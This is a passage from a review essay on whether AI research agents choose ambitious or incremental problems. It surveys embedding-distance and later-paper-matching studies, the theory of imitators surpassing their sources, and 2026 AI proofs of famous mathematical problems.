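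Bao and colleagues compared models that reason with different models that don't, so other differences between the models could explain part of their result. The keyword experiments avoid this problem because they varied the reasoning effort within each model. They also suggest that reasoning is an inefficient way to get variety. Verbalized sampling, a prompting method that asks a model for several answers and their probabilities, produced at least as much variety at low effort as an ordinary prompt did at high effort, with at least 80% fewer reasoning tokens. Neither more reasoning nor verbalized sampling noticeably changed how other language models rated the originality of the ideas.

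## Whether AI proposals stay near existing work and anticipate later papers

Models often propose connecting separate literatures, as Chen and colleagues found, but such an idea can stay close to both literatures or go well beyond them. Researchers have tried to measure how far proposals depart from existing work in three ways:

- **Distance from the seed papers:** how different a proposal is in meaning from the papers the model started with.
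- **Density of the surrounding literature:** how many existing papers are close to the proposal in meaning.
- **Match with later papers:** whether researchers went on to publish the same idea.

The first two rely on an embedding program, which represents a text's meaning as a list of numbers. If each list is scaled so that its squares add up to 1, multiplying two lists number by number and adding the results gives their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical lists and near 0 for lists from unrelated texts. Embedding distance is 1 minus this similarity.

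### How far agents move from their starting papers

Tang and Yang gave agents 11,520 sets of five related papers from 12 fields and used five systems to generate ideas. The simplest system made one request to a model, while the others could also search the literature and revise or debate their ideas. The agents were told to propose novel ideas, and in one system, Agent Laboratory, they were told to propose an idea "unlike anything seen before".

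Tang and Yang first used a language model to reduce every idea and human paper to its research question and method, which should limit the effect of format. They then calculated three measures. Breadth is the average distance between ideas in the same research area, which they compared with the breadth of the human seed papers. Distance from the seeds is the distance between an idea and the average of its five seed papers, which they compared with the distance for later human papers that cited at least one of those seeds. Keyword coverage is the share of a field's most frequent keywords in the following year that appear in the ideas.

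| Source | Breadth | Distance from seeds | Next year's keywords covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human papers | 0.599 | 0.410 | 36.5% |
| All AI ideas | 0.554 | 0.322 | 28.5% |
| One direct request | 0.546 | 0.265 | 33.1% |
| AI Scientist | 0.548 | 0.320 | 32.8% |
| ResearchAgent | 0.570 | 0.313 | 23.4% |
| Co-Scientist | 0.563 | 0.328 | 28.2% |
| Agent Laboratory | 0.541 | 0.382 | 25.0% |

AI ideas were closer to the seeds than human papers in all 12 fields, and less varied in every field except mathematics.

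All five systems ran on the same models, but they differed in how close their ideas stayed to the seeds. Ideas from a direct request were 0.144 closer to the seeds than human papers were, while Agent Laboratory's were only 0.027 closer. The training text therefore can't be the only thing that determines how far a model moves from the seeds. Agent Laboratory's ideas were farther from the seeds than those from a direct request, but they covered fewer of the next year's keywords and were the most alike of any system's ideas.

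Keyword coverage is also a doubtful sign of ambition, because the most frequent keywords belong to the most popular topics. A paper that opened a neglected area would cover few of them.

Four of the five models were small, with 8 to 35 billion parameters. The fifth, GPT-5.4, accounted for only 2,400 of the 232,800 runs, all with seed papers from 2022. Its ideas had the lowest breadth of the five models (0.518) and were closer to the seeds than those of the four small models (0.289). These results don't suggest that more capable models explore more widely, but they are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

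### Whether later papers are a fair comparison

A human paper needed to cite only one of the five seeds to count as later work. Its authors may have cited that seed for a dataset or as background and never read the other four, whereas the agents were given all five.

Measuring distance from the average of the seeds makes this problem worse. Suppose that every pair among the five seeds has a cosine similarity of 0.5. The similarity between any one seed and their average is then

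√((1 + 4 × 0.5) / 5) = 0.77

An exact copy of one seed would therefore have a distance of 0.23, while an even blend of all five that added nothing would have a distance of zero. By this measure, researchers who extend one paper will look more adventurous than a model that combines five. Since models favour combining papers, part of the gap may reflect how many papers an idea draws on instead of how far it goes beyond them.

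*Do Embedding-Map Distances Guide LLM Ideation?* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) avoided the averaging problem by starting from a single computer science paper each time. Language models' ideas were still closer to the source paper than later papers citing it were, by 0.149. Two other wordings of the request gave similar gaps of 0.135 and 0.130. The gap depended much more on which human papers were used for comparison, and fell to 0.048 for papers that truly continued the source's work.

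Aguilar Martín also had a model rewrite the citing papers as proposals, to check whether format explained the difference. The gap was 0.112 when the model had access to the source paper while rewriting and 0.232 when it didn't. So the models' ideas seem to stay closer to their starting point than human work does, but estimates of the gap range from about 0.05 to 0.23.

Asking a model to revise its idea without giving it any criticism also increased the distance. In one sample of GPT-4o's ideas, this produced about half or more of the increase that a real critique did.

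None of this evidence shows that AI proposals stay close to existing work because the models learned from typical machine learning papers. The agents stayed near the papers in their instructions, which may not resemble the most common papers in their training text. A model trained only on landmark papers might also stay close to whatever papers it was given.

### New methods for old questions

Tang and Yang also had a language model compare the question and method of each idea with those in the seed papers. Only 10.5% of the ideas asked a research question that was absent from the seeds, but 90.4% used a new method. The agents almost always kept an existing question in computer science and the natural sciences, and asked new ones more often in sociology and business.

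This is closer than embedding distance to the definition of incremental research, which is partly about keeping the same question. It also agrees with Kanke's finding that agents rarely opened a new direction when they could choose one. But Tang and Yang give no equivalent figure for human papers. The agents would be only slightly more conservative than people if 15% of later human papers asked a new question, but far more conservative if 50% did.

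A new method for an old question can also be ambitious, as the Transformer was for translation.

### Crowded and sparse parts of the literature

An idea's position among existing papers might also indicate its likely quality. Tang and Yang estimated each idea's impact from the citations of the 20 most similar human papers, adjusted for research area and year. The ideas averaged 0.387, compared with 0.492 for later human papers. However, they scored each human paper by its own citations, which the citations of similar papers predict only weakly (a correlation of 0.155). The later papers might also have scored lower if Tang and Yang had scored them the same way as the ideas.

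In *Following the Crowd*, Zampa (2026) asked whether AI agents do better work where more literature exists. Zampa studied papers from a University of Zurich project in which agents write complete economics papers from public data. An AI judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, compares each paper head-to-head with other papers from the project and with articles from leading journals. Each paper receives an Elo rating, as in chess.

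Zampa measured density using about 1.67 million abstracts of economics papers published since 2000. For each paper, Zampa found the 100 most similar abstracts and calculated

S = (1/100) × Σ exp((s − 1) / τ)

where s is the similarity of each neighbour and τ controls how quickly its weight falls with distance. At Zampa's main setting, τ = 0.1, a neighbour with a similarity of 0.9 has a weight of 0.37 and one with a similarity of 0.7 has a weight of 0.05. The score therefore depends mostly on whether a paper has very close neighbours.

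| | AI-written papers | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Papers collected | 981 | 41 |
| Average Elo rating | 1,263 | 1,743 |
| Change in rating for one standard deviation more density | +45.0 | +10.8 |
| 95% interval for the change | 6.9 to 83.1 | −34.3 to 56.0 |

AI-written papers did better in crowded areas, while human papers showed no clear pattern. On the usual Elo scale, a 45-point advantage would give a paper a 56% chance of beating an otherwise equal one. That advantage is small compared with the 480-point gap between the human and AI-written papers.

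Density may not matter more for AI-written papers than for human ones. With only 41 human papers, the interval for the change includes 45, so density could matter just as much for them. A direct test of the difference was inconclusive for Elo ratings, though a second rating system showed a stronger effect for AI-written papers. All the human papers also came from leading journals, so they had already passed a demanding selection.

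Zampa acknowledges that the AI judge might prefer familiar topics. If the effect is real, it fits the idea that models work best on topics their training text covers most richly. But the effect concerns how well agents carried out their projects, not which projects they chose. Agents that asked bold questions about neglected subjects and answered them badly would produce the same pattern. Keeping only the highest-rated papers would then discard the bold ones, even if the agents had proposed many.

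Sparse areas are not reliably promising either. Aguilar Martín grouped computer science papers from before 2023 by meaning and found that groups in sparse areas did not grow faster afterwards. Recent growth predicted later growth better than sparsity did. In other collections, video games unlike earlier ones got slightly better reviews, but patent applications unlike earlier ones were slightly less likely to succeed.

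### Looking for an idea in later papers

Comparing an idea with later papers shows whether researchers found something like it worth doing. In *HINDSIGHT*, Jiang (2026) asked Llama-3.3-70B for 200 machine learning ideas and searched for them among 27,589 papers from June 2023 to December 2025. The model wrote half from a seed paper and a search of earlier literature, and half from only a topic name.

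Of the ideas written with the literature, 81% matched a later paper, compared with 42% of those written without it. An AI judge gave both groups almost the same overall score. Among the ideas written with the literature, those the judge rated more novel were less likely to match influential later work (a correlation of −0.29).

Jiang concludes that AI judges overvalue ideas that merely sound new. This may be true, and in one supporting example the judge gave 8 out of 10 to a vague plan for a game-theoretic framework that matched no later paper. But an original idea is also less likely to appear in someone else's paper within 30 months, and Jiang accepts that the method may undervalue such ideas.

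The figures also depend on the threshold for a match. Jiang required an embedding similarity of at least 0.96, but most machine learning texts scored between 0.91 and 0.98, and at 0.93 nearly every idea matched something. The model's training data also ran until December 2023, six months into the period it was supposed to anticipate. One idea that Jiang counted as a success matched IP-Adapter, a method for controlling image generators that appeared in August 2023, so the idea may have come from the training data.

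Vague ideas can match later papers more easily than specific ones. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for five forecasts on each of 52 machine learning topics at each of 12 monthly dates. An AI judge then looked for papers from roughly the next four months with a similar problem and method. When the models worked from a summary of recent papers, at least one of the five forecasts matched a later paper in 75.6% of cases for GPT-4.1 and 94.9% for the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

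A separate assessment, made without knowledge of the outcomes, found that the smaller model's forecasts were broader. A forecast that someone will make image classifiers more robust, for example, is almost certain to come true but gives a researcher no specific idea to pursue. Li and colleagues don't attribute the model's whole advantage to breadth, because in several settings it remained ahead under a stricter definition of a match. They also warn that vagueness can make embedding distance misleading, since a vague idea may be far from every earlier paper while a useful extension stays close.

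In *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give stronger evidence that models can anticipate research. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 100 ideas based on each of 30 NeurIPS 2025 papers. Another model compared each idea's contributions with the eight most similar earlier papers and the eight most similar later papers that cited the paper the idea was based on. Of the 3,000 ideas, 407 (14%) had a contribution that appeared in the later papers and none that appeared in the earlier ones. The later papers came out after March 2026, and the model's training data ended in January, so it could hardly have memorized them.

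Several of the 407 ideas may have anticipated the same paper, and an earlier paper outside the nearest eight might already have contained the contribution. An idea that other researchers published within a few months may also have been an obvious next step. The result shows that models sometimes have new ideas that researchers consider worth pursuing, but it doesn't show that those ideas are ambitious.

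Many AI research systems discard proposals that look too similar to earlier papers, but this can also remove good research. Liu and colleagues tested seven such checks and found that the ones that caught the most disguised copies of published papers also tended to reject the most ideas that researchers later published. Their own check, which compares individual contributions instead of whole proposals, caught 97% of the copies and rejected only 1.5% of the later-published ideas.

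### Comparing proposals with a whole year of research

The share of ideas that match later papers is hard to interpret unless we know how often human papers match one another. Zhong and colleagues had six models write more than 90,000 proposals in four areas of machine learning, using only literature up to 2025. For each 2026 paper, a language model then checked whether the most similar proposals had the same type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach or research plan. It also compared the 2026 papers with one another to measure how often human papers match.

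Rarer kinds of agreement counted for more. Among human papers on machine learning systems, for example, 28.3% shared their problem with another human paper, but only 4.0% shared their approach, so agreement on the approach had about two and a half times the weight of agreement on the problem.

On average, the proposals reached about 18% of the human level for ideas and 26% for citations. The human level for ideas was only 10.5% to 13.9%, depending on the area, so after weighting, the proposals covered roughly 2% of what the human papers contained.

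The researchers behind the 2026 papers had an advantage because they could read one another's new work during the year, and the same group might publish two related papers. Zhong and colleagues therefore treat the human level as a reference line rather than a score achieved under equal conditions. Increasing the number of proposals from 300 to the number of human papers, up to 17 times more, raised the match only slightly, so the number of proposals was not the main problem.

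The four newer models, which might have seen some of the 2026 papers during training, reached about 14% of the human level for ideas, compared with about 26% for the two older models, which could not have seen them. None of the six was among the strongest models available in late 2026.

AI proposals overlap with human papers more in problems than in approaches, which is partly normal because human papers overlap with each other in the same way. In machine learning systems, proposals from Llama 4 Scout, an older Meta model, matched 7.1% of human problems and 0.8% of human approaches when the model chose its own topics. These rates are about a quarter and a fifth, respectively, of those between human papers. Most of the model's drop from problems to approaches therefore reflects how much more specific approaches are than problems. DeepSeek-V4-Flash usually fell further below the human rate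 on approaches than on problems.

A proposal that doesn't match a later paper isn't necessarily less ambitious. One example concerns language models that use only a few of their many parts, called experts, for each token. On a small device, most experts have to be kept in slow storage, and fetching them takes time. A 2026 paper describes retraining such a model to reuse recently fetched experts. One AI proposal contained the same idea. Another proposal from the same AI would leave the network unchanged and use the topic of the request to predict which experts it needs, so it did not match the paper.

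### Repeating earlier literature less than people do

Zhong and colleagues ran the same comparison against the earlier literature. In automated research, 10.3% of the weighted content of human papers from 2026 already appeared in similar papers from 2025 or before, compared with 4.2% to 6.3% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proposals. Of the human papers, 3.4% shared their approach with an earlier paper, compared with at most 0.5% of the proposals.

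This result and the finding that AI ideas stay closer to existing work can both be true, because the studies measured different things. Tang and Yang measured how similar ideas were in overall meaning to five chosen papers, while Zhong and colleagues checked whether any similar earlier paper shared a specific idea with the proposal. A model can stay on the topic of its seed papers but combine their methods in a way nobody has published, so its proposal would be close in meaning to earlier work without repeating any of it.

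Repeating less also doesn't make the proposals more original. Zhong and colleagues point out that human papers include continuations of earlier projects by the same group, which naturally share an approach. A model has no earlier projects to continue. The comparison covered only one model in one area, so the result may not hold more widely.

### What reviewers thought of the proposals

A proposal that matches no later paper might be an opportunity that everyone missed. To find out, Zhong and colleagues asked 11 experienced reviewers to assess 96 proposals and 96 papers from 2026 without telling them which were which. Each document received two reviews. The table gives average scores, rescaled from 0 to 100.

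| Source | Contribution | Feasibility | Expected success | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human papers | 54.0 | 75.4 | 70.7 | 49.5 |
| All AI proposals | 45.3 | 63.8 | 50.4 | 38.5 |
| AI proposals that matched a paper | 45.5 | 66.2 | 54.2 | 39.2 |
| AI proposals that matched none | 45.1 | 61.5 | 46.6 | 37.9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 17.7 | 55.5 | 35.9 | 22.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 63.5 | 67.2 | 61.7 | 46.9 |

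Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas of any model, but reviewers gave its proposals the lowest overall rating. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched far fewer, but reviewers rated its proposals' contributions above those of the human papers. The exact scores are uncertain because each model had only 16 proposals. Still, how well a model anticipated researchers' ideas was a poor guide to the quality of its proposals here.

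Within the whole group too, proposals that matched a paper scored nearly the same on contribution and overall quality as those that didn't. The unmatched proposals scored lower on feasibility and expected success, and Zhong and colleagues conclude that they were weaker directions rather than missed opportunities.

That conclusion is plausible, but an ambitious project should also look less likely to succeed. For example, reviewers in early 2017 might reasonably have given a plan to replace recurrent networks a low chance of success. The unmatched proposals' lower expected success and equal contribution could therefore mean either that they were worse or that they were riskier.

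The reviewers also saw each document's abstract. A finished paper's abstract usually reports that the method worked, while a proposal can only predict that it will. This could explain much of the 20-point gap in expected success between human papers and proposals. The reviewers could often guess the source as well. They labelled 86% of the proposals as AI-generated, but also 39% of the human papers, and any prejudice against AI writing could have lowered the scores.

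### Why these measures miss ambition

In early 2017, a researcher might have proposed adding a second attention component to a recurrent translation network, or removing the recurrent part and keeping only attention. Only the second proposal gave up an assumption that most of the field shared. But both concern the same task, datasets and earlier papers, so their embeddings would probably be about equally close to existing work. Researchers might well have published both within a year, and reviewers would probably have considered the first more likely to succeed.

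A proposal's closeness to earlier papers mainly indicates whether it stays on their topic, and a match with a later paper indicates that other researchers also had the idea and thought it worth publishing. Expert ratings are better evidence of whether an idea is sound and useful, but a routine project can be both. Combining the three scores would not solve the problem, because a proposal could be far from earlier work, match no later paper and get a low rating because it is too vague to test.

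A more direct measure could be based on the definition of incremental research. Experts could list the assumptions that a set of seed papers shares, and reviewers could record which of them each proposal drops and whether it gives a good reason. The reviewers would need to assess later human papers in the same way, after someone had rewritten them as proposals without their results. These papers should build on the same seeds, not just cite one of them in passing.

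## Whether imitation can exceed the average of its training data

Even if most machine learning papers are incremental, a model that learned from them might propose research that isn't. Researchers have trained chess models that play better than anyone whose games they learned from, so at least in chess, it is wrong to assume that an imitator can do no better than the average of what it imitates. People who expect models to propose incremental research often make this assumption. But the chess result depended on particular conditions, and choosing research problems meets only some of them.

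### What a perfect imitator would produce

Training loss is lowest when a model's probabilities match the true frequencies, because the average loss in any context x has two parts:

−Σ f(y|x) log h(y|x) = H(f) + KL(f‖h)

Here f is the true frequency of each continuation y, and h is the model's probability for it. H(f), the unpredictability of the text, doesn't depend on the model, and KL(f‖h) is zero only if f and h are identical. A perfect imitator therefore produces even rare continuations at their true frequency. If 1% of the research proposals that follow some context are excellent, 1% of the imitator's proposals in that context will be excellent too.

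This imitator's proposals are, on average, only as good as those in its training text, but people can select the better ones. If 1% of its proposals are excellent, the chance of at least one excellent proposal among 300 is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95%. Finding it is harder. Suppose a reviewer approves 80% of excellent proposals and 10% of the rest. The reviewer would approve about 32 of the 300, and two or three of those would be excellent. This review would raise the share of excellent proposals from 1% to 7.5%, but someone would still have to work through about 30 projects to benefit.

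### Beating every player in the training data

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, asked whether a model could do better without a reviewer. They say that a model transcends its sources if its average reward R on some task is higher than that of the best individual it learned from:

R(model) > max(R(expert 1), …, R(expert k))

Outperforming the best expert is a much higher standard than beating the average. The paper's first result is that plain imitation can't meet this standard if every expert is equally likely to have supplied the answer to any given question. The model's answers are then an even mixture of the experts' answers, so its average reward is the average of theirs, which can't exceed the best expert's.

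Lowering the sampling temperature can change this. Suppose that in some chess position each player finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise picks one of four worse moves, each 15% of the time. A model that imitates the players perfectly also finds the best move 40% of the time at a temperature (T) of 1. At T = 0.5 it does so 64% of the time, and at T = 0 it always does, because it always plays the most common move. Low temperature works like a vote among the players, in which the best move wins because the mistakes are split among four other moves.

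Zhang and colleagues prove that a model outperforms the best expert it learned from at every sufficiently low temperature if and only if always choosing the most probable answer would outperform that expert. They describe two situations in which this holds. In one, a single expert is usually right and otherwise answers at random. In the other, several experts each know a different part of the subject and guess elsewhere. Suppose two players each know a different half of all positions perfectly and choose randomly among four moves in the rest. Each player finds the best move 62.5% of the time. In any position, the best move gets 62.5% of their combined choices and each of the other three gets 12.5%, so the most common move is always the best one.

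The proofs assume unlimited training data and a model that can learn any pattern in it. They also assume the model faces only the kinds of situations it was trained on, which is a serious restriction for research.

### The chess experiment

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues took about a billion games that people played on the website Lichess in 2023 and trained separate models on games by players rated at most 1,000, 1,300 and 1,500. Each model learned only to predict the next character in the written record of a game, without being given a board, the rules or the players' ratings. The researchers then had each model play 300 games against three levels of the chess program Stockfish, whose strength they had calibrated on Lichess.

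At a temperature close to zero, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached a rating of about 1,500. By the usual formula, even a player rated 1,450 would score about 93% against one rated 1,000. At a temperature of one, the models did not surpass the players they had learned from, as the theory predicts.

The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 failed to exceed 1,500 at any temperature. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1,000 is roughly a 1,500 player who makes random mistakes, but that random mistakes alone don't explain the gap between 1,500 and 2,000 players. In positions common enough to compare, the stronger players' moves were less varied. If these players mostly make the same mistakes, a vote among them will repeat those mistakes. The evidence for this explanation is limited because it comes from three models and mainly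 covers the opening and the endgame.

The gains were also concentrated in a few positions. By Stockfish's estimate, lowering the temperature raised the weakest model's chance of winning by about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in some positions. This suggests that the model improved mainly by avoiding occasional blunders. Zhang and colleagues say their results are not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond the reach of human experts.

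A research agent might benefit in the same way. Researchers forget to set aside test data or misread a result for many different reasons, and a model that follows the most common practice would avoid many of these mistakes, whether or not the project was ambitious.

### When most people make the same choice for the same reason

Suppose that in a second position, 45% of players choose a tempting bad move, 25% find the best move, and 10% choose each of three others. The table compares a perfect imitator's success in the two positions.

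| Temperature | Best move found when mistakes are scattered | Best move found when one mistake is common |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 21% |
| 0.25 | 93% | 9% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

When most people make the same mistake, the procedure that corrected the players' errors removes the right answer, because it discards uncommon choices whether they are blunders or insights.

Choosing a research project is probably more like the second position. Researchers choose safe projects partly because they all need publications, face similar reviewers and have limited time. These pressures bias them in the same direction, so adding more researchers to the vote doesn't cancel the bias. The earlier temperature example about types of paper has the same problem, but the concern here is whether the most common choice is a good one.

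The scientists' ratings in the study by Bao and colleagues contain both kinds of bias. Averaging many scientists' ratings would remove much of each scientist's preference for hypotheses like their own, because those hypotheses differed. It would keep the preference for likely hypotheses over new ones if most scientists share it.

A safe project may be the right choice for a researcher even though the field would gain more if some people took larger risks. For example, a doctoral student with one year of funding left may be right to make a small improvement to a standard method. The model's training data includes the student's choice but not the circumstances that made it sensible.

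Research also differs from chess because the value of a project depends on what other people are working on, whereas a good chess move is no worse for being popular. If a thousand people ask a model for a research problem and all receive the one most researchers would choose, most of them will duplicate one another's work, even if that problem was the best choice for each of them individually.

### Three ways to surpass one's sources

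Some of the same researchers extended the theory a year later. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish three ways an imitator can do better than each of its sources, and credit Tom Cunningham with a similar list from 2023. They tested each way using a network of facts about invented people, places and other things. Simulated experts, each with some true and some false beliefs, wrote paragraphs about these facts. The researchers trained a small language model on the paragraphs and asked it to complete statements.

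**Denoising** is the same effect as the vote in the chess example. Each expert knew a fixed share of the facts and had a random false belief about each remaining fact. With 100 experts who were each right about only 20% of the facts, the model completed more than 80% of the statements correctly at a temperature of zero. At a temperature of one, it was about as accurate as a single expert.

**Selection** means relying on whoever knows the subject. A lawyer is more likely than a cryptographer to write about law, so a model that imitates text about law is mostly imitating lawyers. This can work even if everyone else shares the same misconception. For two experts, a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that a model can beat both by this route only if

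E[(r_a(x) − r_b(x)) × (g_a(x) − g_b(x))] > 0

where r is the quality of an expert's answers to question x, g is the share of the text on x that the expert wrote, and E is the average over the questions in the test. Roughly, whoever answers a question better must also tend to write more about it.

The experiment divided the facts into 5,000 areas and varied how strictly the experts kept to what they knew. For example, one expert might be right about 90% of the facts in one area and 5% in another. At the strictest setting, that expert wrote down 90% of the facts that came up in the first area and 5% in the second. At the loosest, the expert wrote down 92% and 24%. Stricter experts produced more accurate models. With enough strict experts, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect, even though each expert knew only a small part of the facts.

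**Generalisation** means combining knowledge that no single source had. For example, one expert might know which company a person works for and another might know where that company is based, but neither could say which city the person's employer is in. Abreu and colleagues gave a larger model the separate facts and up to 80,000 examples of such combinations within one expert's area. The model then correctly answered 34% of the questions that required two experts' knowledge, compared with 20% for simple guessing strategies. Rewording the training paragraphs in several ways raised this to 37%.

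When the model could write down the intermediate fact before answering, its accuracy rose above 60%. Each step then required only something that one expert knew, so the model could select that knowledge instead of having to generalise.

### Which of these could help a model choose problems

Denoising would help with individual quirks, such as a researcher's attachment to a favourite method, but not with the pressures that most researchers share.

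Selection works only if people who choose problems well write more of the relevant text, and academic careers may produce the opposite. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that one researcher produces an outstanding paper in the time another publishes four middling ones. The second has written 80% of their combined papers. In the formula, the first researcher's difference in quality is positive and difference in output is negative, so the product is negative and the condition fails. Advice about how to choose problems may meet the condition better, because successful scientists are probably more likely than others to write it and find readers. But there is far less of it, and general advice doesn't identify a good problem in a particular field.

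Generalisation looks more promising. If researchers in one field describe an obstacle and researchers in another have a method that would overcome it, a model that has learned from both could propose a project that neither group would think of. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that models tend to propose connections. In the artificial network, though, each question specified which facts to combine and had a correct answer. A model looking for a research project can combine almost any two topics, and the result will usually sound reasonable. Being able to generalise doesn't ensure that the model can judge whether the project is worth a year's work.

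Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework leaves out what they call skill discovery. They don't elaborate, but the term presumably covers abilities that none of the sources had and that can't be produced by combining the abilities they did have. If Wolf is right that breakthroughs start from questions that contradict accepted knowledge, some of the most important research may require such abilities.

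### Asking for exceptional work

A prompt can act as a form of selection when users ask for a proposal like one an exceptional researcher would write, since they are trying to make the model imitate the best authors in its training text instead of the typical ones. This was impossible in the chess experiment because the game records had no ratings to label strong play. Text about research has such labels, including awards, citations, reviews and authors' descriptions of their own work. How much a prompt can achieve depends on how reliable these labels are.

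Suppose that one paper in 1,000 is a landmark, and that authors call their work groundbreaking in half of the landmark papers and in 5% of the others. Among papers that contain the word, the share of landmarks is

(0.5 × 0.001) / (0.5 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999) = 0.99%

Asking a perfect imitator for a groundbreaking paper would therefore make a landmark paper ten times as likely, but 99% of the results would still be ordinary papers with large claims. Reviewers reward originality, so authors have good reason to make such claims, which makes "groundbreaking" a less useful label.

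At this rate, a specialised area with 2,000 papers would have about two landmarks. A model would have little basis for telling which of their features mattered, since the two might share a dataset, a laboratory or a style of title by chance. It could draw on landmarks in other areas, but it would then have to work out what an important idea would look like in this one. Sutskever's proposal to ask what a person of great insight would do requires even more extrapolation, since there may be no examples of such a person.

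Asking a model for a specific kind of change may work better than asking it for great research. Researchers have written many papers that replace a standard component or test a common assumption, so a model has plenty of examples to learn from. Someone would still have to decide which component to replace or which assumption to test.

The messages people send during a project can also affect how much a model attempts. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* describes how Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that a certain set of the inputs at which the Riemann zeta function equals zero all lie on one line. The function is closely tied to the distribution of the prime numbers.

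Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner asked it to try again and otherwise mostly sent messages such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself". Over the next day and a half, Claude coordinated about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's arguments. It proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the line, up from the previous best of 41.6%, but did not prove the hypothesis in that attempt.

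Claude at first doubted that it could make progress, and Anthropic suggests it may have learned this doubt from text about the difficulty of open problems and the limits of AI. If so, imitation had made the model less ambitious than its abilities justified, and a prompt partly corrected the problem. But the second attempt also involved far more work than the first. To tell whether the prompt or the extra work made the difference, Anthropic would have to repeat the second attempt with the same amount of computing and neutral messages.

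The proof is also a good example of generalisation. In 1973 Hugh Montgomery introduced techniques that assumed the hypothesis was true. Several mathematicians had recently removed that assumption, and Claude combined their results with a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri. Everything Claude used was already in the literature, but nobody had combined it in this way. The result looks rather like an unusually large benchmark gain, since mathematicians had been raising the same percentage for decades.

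### Proofs of famous problems

AI models had gone much further by 2 December 2026, when Anthropic published a paper, with Claude as its author, that settled the invariant subspace problem. A linear operator is a rule that sends each point of a space to a point in the same space and preserves addition and scaling. Every linear operator on a space with finitely many dimensions and complex coordinates maps at least one line through the origin into itself, which lets mathematicians break a complicated operator into simpler parts. The problem was whether something similar holds in a Hilbert space, an infinite-dimensional space that still has lengths and angles. There, the line is replaced by a smaller closed subspace other than the zero point, and the operators are those that stretch lengths by at most some fixed factor.

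Claude proved in five pages that the answer to the invariant subspace problem is no, by constructing an operator with no nontrivial closed invariant subspace. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) describes how often experts had got the problem wrong. In 2013 Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo announced a proof that the answer was yes, then withdrew it after a gap was found. In 2023 Per Enflo, who had helped to settle the problem for a wider class of spaces, posted a paper that also argued for yes. Claude would have reached the wrong answer if it had copied the conclusion of either attempt.

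Anthropic also released a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) independently rebuilt that version and ran it through three checking programs, all of which accepted it. The audit also confirmed that the formal statement concerns Hilbert spaces, and not only the wider class of spaces for which mathematicians had known counterexamples since the 1980s.

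According to Matemáticas y sus fronteras, Claude found the operator after reading a construction, based on an OpenAI result from October, that solved a more modest version of the problem. OpenAI's construction kept the operator's building blocks separate. Claude instead linked copies of the same block through small disturbances, and had its proof nine days after reading the earlier work. A reviewer who looked only at the change in technique might have called the proof incremental, but it answered a question that had been open for decades.

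Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge announced on 20 November that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checkers the next day. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

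These results rule out the claim that a model trained on human text can't do better than typical human work. They don't show that imitation alone is enough, because developers also train models with rewards for success, and the agents in these projects could try hundreds of ideas and discard those that failed. The results also don't rule out a narrower sceptical view, that models are far above average at solving problems but ordinary at choosing which problems to solve.

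### Why solving a problem is not evidence of choosing well

People had picked out all these problems long before a model solved them. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) observed in August that AI's greatest mathematical successes had been answers to questions posed by one man, Paul Erdős. People had singled out the Riemann hypothesis for even longer. Williams quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying that people prize such problems partly because they expect a solution to require a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between fields. That expectation is a judgment of research taste, and a model given the problem benefits from that judgment without having to make it.

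*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) contains a declaration by 25 Fields Medal winners. They accept that models can solve major problems, but regard solutions as a means to understanding. They think years of work on hard problems also teach people to formulate new questions, and that people may not learn this if a model gives them the answer. Their concern is mainly for mathematicians, but it also affects what we can infer from a model's solutions. Solving a famous problem has usually been a sign of wider insight in a person, but it may be a weaker sign in a model that reached the solution differently.

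Models may be better at some kinds of problem-solving than others. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) noted in August that models had solved almost all of their most famous problems by finding counterexamples rather than proofs. He also argued that if models were better than people at every part of mathematics, their speed would have produced far more results. Both observations soon became dated, as he expected. A model has since proved the Riemann hypothesis, and OpenAI released 706 significant results at once in October. Neither development involved a model deciding which questions mathematicians should ask.

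A proof is also much easier to check than a choice of problem. Claude's 650 failed ideas used up only computing time, because it could detect each failure and move on. A proof-checking program accepts any valid proof, however unusual the idea behind it, so an approach that nearly every mathematician would have rejected can still succeed. There is no comparable check for whether a model has picked the right question. If it relied on people to judge, their shared preferences would again influence the choice.

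The strongest reason to expect some carry-over is that solving a hard problem involves many smaller choices. Claude had to decide which lemma to try next, which papers to combine and when to give up on an approach. Sumner left all the mathematical decisions to Claude, and it found a worthwhile result he had not asked for. This is evidence of judgment about what to pursue, but the goal was fixed and a bad choice usually became apparent within hours, whereas researchers in a field may need ten years to discover that they were working on the wrong question.

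## What models learn from citations, editors and expert judgments

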